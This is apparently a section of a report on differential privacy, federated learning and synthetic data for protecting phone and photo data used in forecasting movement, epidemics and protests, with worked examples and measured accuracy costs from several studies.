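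### Attacks on totals

Releasing only totals is much safer, but an attacker can sometimes learn about one person by subtracting one total from another. Suppose the officer can query a database that refuses to answer questions about fewer than five people. The officer asks how many residents attended the demonstration, then how many attended excluding 24-year-old men on Karim's street. If Karim is the only such man, a difference of one between the two totals shows that he attended, and no difference shows that he did not.

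Published tables can also leak information if there are enough of them. The US Census Bureau tested the tables from its 2010 census and concluded that an attacker could use them to re-identify at least 17 percent of the population. Critics disputed this, partly because many different sets of records fit the same tables and the attacker might not know which was correct. A later attack by a group that included Census Bureau researchers was 95 percent accurate for the most vulnerable records.

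### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guards against such attacks by adding random noise to the results. Let *M* be a procedure that involves chance and turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

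Here exp(ε) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.1, including Karim's data can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 10, up to about 22,000 times. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, so the limit can occasionally fail.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. An attacker who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Karim is in the data can become at most exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) certain of it, which is 73 percent when ε is 1. Forecasters can use a protected total in as many models as they like without weakening the guarantee, but every new release from the original records uses up more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. The guarantee covers only individuals, so a militia could still use an accurate total to find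 a minority group.

A publisher can use the Laplace mechanism for counts. It adds a random number *x*, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−ε|*x*|/Δ), where Δ is the most one person can change the result. For the number of people at a demonstration, Δ is 1. Suppose the true count is 20 without Karim and 21 with him. The probability of publishing a number close to *y* is proportional to exp(−ε|*y* − 20|) without him and exp(−ε|*y* − 21|) with him. The distances from *y* to 20 and to 21 differ by at most 1, so the probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(ε), as the definition requires.

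### What the noise does to large and small counts

The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of Δ√2/ε. For one count with ε = 1, that is about 1.4 people, whether the true count is 20 or 5,000.

If the company publishes a count every day for 30 days and the same person could be in all of them, it can use an ε of only 1/30 per day to keep the total at 1. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to 30√2, or about 42.

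| | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of a count of 5,000 | As a share of a count of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single count | 1.4 | 0.03% | 7% |
| Each of 30 daily counts | 42 | 0.8% | 212% |

A ministry would still notice a 10 percent rise in the large district's daily count, because 500 extra people is almost 12 times the standard deviation, but it could not distinguish 20 people from none in the village.

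The company can reduce the noise by releasing less. If the ministry only needs to know how many different people visited the district during the month, each person counts once and the standard deviation falls back to 1.4. Combining villages into a province also helps, because the count grows while the noise stays the same. But both changes remove detail about when or where people gathered, which an early warning may need.

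Differential privacy therefore suits forecasts of large numbers, such as arrivals at a border, much better than forecasts that depend on a few people. Suppose the chair of a union committee alone decides whether to block a road, and the records list the members in favour. With ε = 1, a forecast from any protected version of that list has an expected Brier score no better than about 0.20, compared with 0 for the list itself and 0.25 for no information, because the forecaster can never be more than 73 percent sure whether the chair is on the list. A small loss of accuracy on provincial totals is therefore not evidence that the loss will be small in cases like this.

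So far, the company has had access to the true records. In local differential privacy, each phone adds noise before sending anything. With ε = 1, a phone could report truthfully with 73 percent probability whether its owner was at the demonstration, and otherwise give the opposite answer. Nobody would hold a reliable record of who attended, but the estimated total would be much less accurate. With 10,000 phones, the standard deviation of its error would be about 96 people, compared with 1.4 when the company adds the noise.

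### Protecting a trip or protecting a person

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless the publisher states what it protects. A 2019 study of cities by Aleix Bassolas and colleagues used weekly counts of trips by 300 million Google Maps users, protected with an ε of 0.66. According to the study, the data could make an attacker at most about 16 percent more certain than a random guess that a given person was included. This follows from the formula above, since exp(0.66)/(1 + exp(0.66)) is 66 percent, 16 points above the 50 percent of a random guess.

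Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, objected that this limit protects a single trip, but most people make many. One of the three researchers had made 32 different trips in a week, and they calculated that the same attacker would be 95.4 percent certain that he was in the data. Allowing for up to 70 different trips a week, they put the total ε for one person at 46.2 per week and about 2,400 for the year of data.

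The critics acknowledged that the attacker they assumed, who knows everyone else's records, is probably unrealistic when a company shares totals with trusted researchers. In *Reply to*, their response to the criticism, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) describe the data as highly aggregated. The totals may well have been safe in practice, but the 16 percent limit did not apply to a person who made many trips. A ministry that buys "differentially private" phone data should ask whether ε covers one trip, one day or everything a person did.

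### Measured losses for movement

Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Aggregated Human Mobility*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when phone data is protected. They used counts from the phone company Orange to forecast how many people would be in each of six large regions of Paris half an hour later. They trained neural networks on 65 days of data and tested them on the next seven. To protect privacy, they added noise to the counts before training in some versions and added noise during training in others.

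The protected models' average errors were 0.57 to 2.8 percent higher than those of the best unprotected model. Even the least accurate protected model kept 88 percent of the unprotected model's improvement over a baseline that used the current number of people as its forecast.

The smallest region lost more accuracy than average. The table shows how much the error rose there and in the largest region when the researchers added noise to the counts themselves.

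| ε for each half-hourly count | Largest region (about 117,000 people) | Smallest region (about 4,200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0650 | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| 0.0399 | +1.2% | +3.5% |
| 0.0357 | +1.1% | +7.1% |
| 0.0317 | +0.1% | +11.4% |

Stronger protection made forecasts steadily worse in the smallest region but not in the largest. The researchers report the best of ten attempts for each model, so differences of about 1 percent may be due to chance. But this pattern is expected, because the strictest setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 180 people to every count, which is 4 percent of the average count in the smallest region and 0.2 percent in the largest.

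The privacy guarantee is also weaker than these small values of ε suggest. Someone who was in the data throughout would appear in 3,120 half-hourly counts, and adding up the ε for each count gives a total between 99 and 203. A more exact theorem gives a lower total, about 13 for the strictest setting, but only by allowing a larger chance that the limit fails.

### Measured losses for epidemics and displacement

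Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2024), in *Privacy guarantees for personal mobility data in humanitarian response*, tested whether protected data would change decisions. They simulated epidemics in Afghanistan using journeys from the phone records of about seven million people. In the simulation, officials imposed restrictions wherever estimated infections passed 20 percent. With an ε of 0.5 for each trip, the protected data led to the same decision as the original data 96 to 99 percent of the time for provinces and 72 to 91 percent of the time for districts, where the counts are smaller. These percentages measure agreement with the unprotected model, which could itself be wrong about a real epidemic.

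The three researchers also studied where people went in the week after the 2015 Battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and a 2008 earthquake in Rwanda. At the same ε, the protected totals of people leaving were wrong by 2.5 to 8.3 percent. The protected data identified the three areas with the largest flows with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, which could help an aid agency decide where to send tents.

The researchers protected people instead of individual trips by limiting how many trips each person could contribute, which had mixed effects on accuracy. For provinces after the Battle of Kunduz, the error rose from about 2 percent to between 15 and 18 percent. After the Rwandan earthquake, it fell slightly, to about 5 percent.

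The average person in the epidemic simulation made 14 journeys between provinces in 305 days, which gives a total ε of 7. By the definition of differential privacy, this allows a result to be up to about 1,100 times as likely with that person's journeys in the data as without them. Kohli and colleagues instead describe it as letting an attacker learn at most seven times as much about the person. Frequent travellers have a higher total ε and therefore even less protection.

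In *A standardised differential privacy framework for epidemiological modeling with mobile phone data*, Savi, Yadav and colleagues (2023) simulated epidemics across the 62 counties of New York State. Many of their results stayed close to those they got without adding noise, as long as ε was at least 0.05 for each release. With more noise (a lower ε), the simulated epidemics infected too few people but spread too easily between counties. The noise had added journeys between places that few people travel between, and weakened the links to large cities. The company that supplied the data had already added an undisclosed amount of noise, so the researchers could not compare their results with the true counts.

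| Target | What researchers tested | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Forecasts for six regions of Paris, half an hour ahead | Average error up by 0.6% to 2.8% |
| Epidemics | Simulations in Afghanistan and New York State | Small for provinces, larger for districts and with heavy noise |
| Displacement | Measurements after a battle and an earthquake, not forecasts | Totals wrong by 2.5% to 8.3% at ε = 0.5 per trip |
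| Protests, riots or new wars | None of these studies tested them | Unknown |

The Kunduz results come closest to forecasting unrest, but they describe how people moved after the fighting. Kohli and colleagues note that others have used phone data to flag riots and violence against civilians. Researchers should therefore be able to test how much privacy protection reduces forecast accuracy by running the same model on the original and the protected totals.

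The loss of accuracy would probably depend on how early the warning is needed. Noise with a standard deviation of 42 could easily hide the 20 people who met to plan a march the week before, but not a crowd of 5,000 that has already gathered.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Suppose five phone companies want to build a model that forecasts protests. A central server sends each company the current version. Each company trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out for another round. The same method can work with individual phones in place of companies.

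Federated learning avoids creating one database that a single leak could expose. But each company still processes personal data, and the model changes it sends can reveal some of that data. Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* that attackers can partly or fully reconstruct training examples from a model's gradients, which are used to calculate these changes.

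An attacker may also be able to tell from the finished model whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Encryption can hide each company's changes from the server, and differential privacy can limit what the finished model reveals, but its noise again reduces accuracy. The phone-data studies described above did not use federated learning, so they do not show how it would affect forecasts.

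### Synthetic data and protest photographs

Synthetic data are records that a model generates to resemble real ones. An analyst can study them without seeing anyone's actual record. But the model is trained on real people's records and may reproduce parts of them, so synthetic data are not automatically anonymous.

Archbold and colleagues applied this idea to photographs of protests. Researchers use such photographs to estimate how violent a protest was or whether police were present, but the pictures also show people's faces. The team trained an image generator on real photographs, about a third of which showed protests. For each real photograph, they generated an artificial picture with the same labels, such as "fire" or "police". They then trained a classifier on the artificial pictures and tested it on 8,153 real photographs they had set aside.

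The classifier recognised most features slightly less accurately than one trained on real photographs. It did much better than one trained on real photographs with differential privacy at ε = 10. The team also tried image generators with built-in differential privacy, but the pictures were too poor to use.

To test privacy, the researchers simulated attackers who tried to tell whether a particular photograph was in the original training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

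| How the classifier was trained | Attacker sees only the classifier's outputs | Attacker sees the entire classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 62% correct | 70% correct |
| Synthetic photographs | 54% correct | 68% correct |
| Real photographs with differential privacy | 51% correct | 50% correct |

Synthetic pictures removed about two thirds of the first attacker's advantage over guessing but only about 12 percent of the second's, so they would help much more against outsiders than against a government agency that has the classifier itself. Differential privacy stopped both attackers, partly because the classifier trained with it had learned so little that its outputs were almost the same for every picture.

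The attack figures may overstate how much the classifiers memorised. Half of the test photographs came from the collection used for training and half from a separate collection of news images, so the attacker may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. However, the researchers assumed the attacker could not see the image generator or the synthetic pictures. Publishing the pictures would create risks this test did not measure, and the researchers warn that the risk grows with the number of pictures.

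The classifier labels photographs of protests that have already happened, so the study does not show whether synthetic data would preserve the early signs of future protests. Image generators tend to produce too few examples of cases that are rare in their training data. If generators of messages or phone records did the same, they could lose the unusual patterns that forecasters of new unrest most need.
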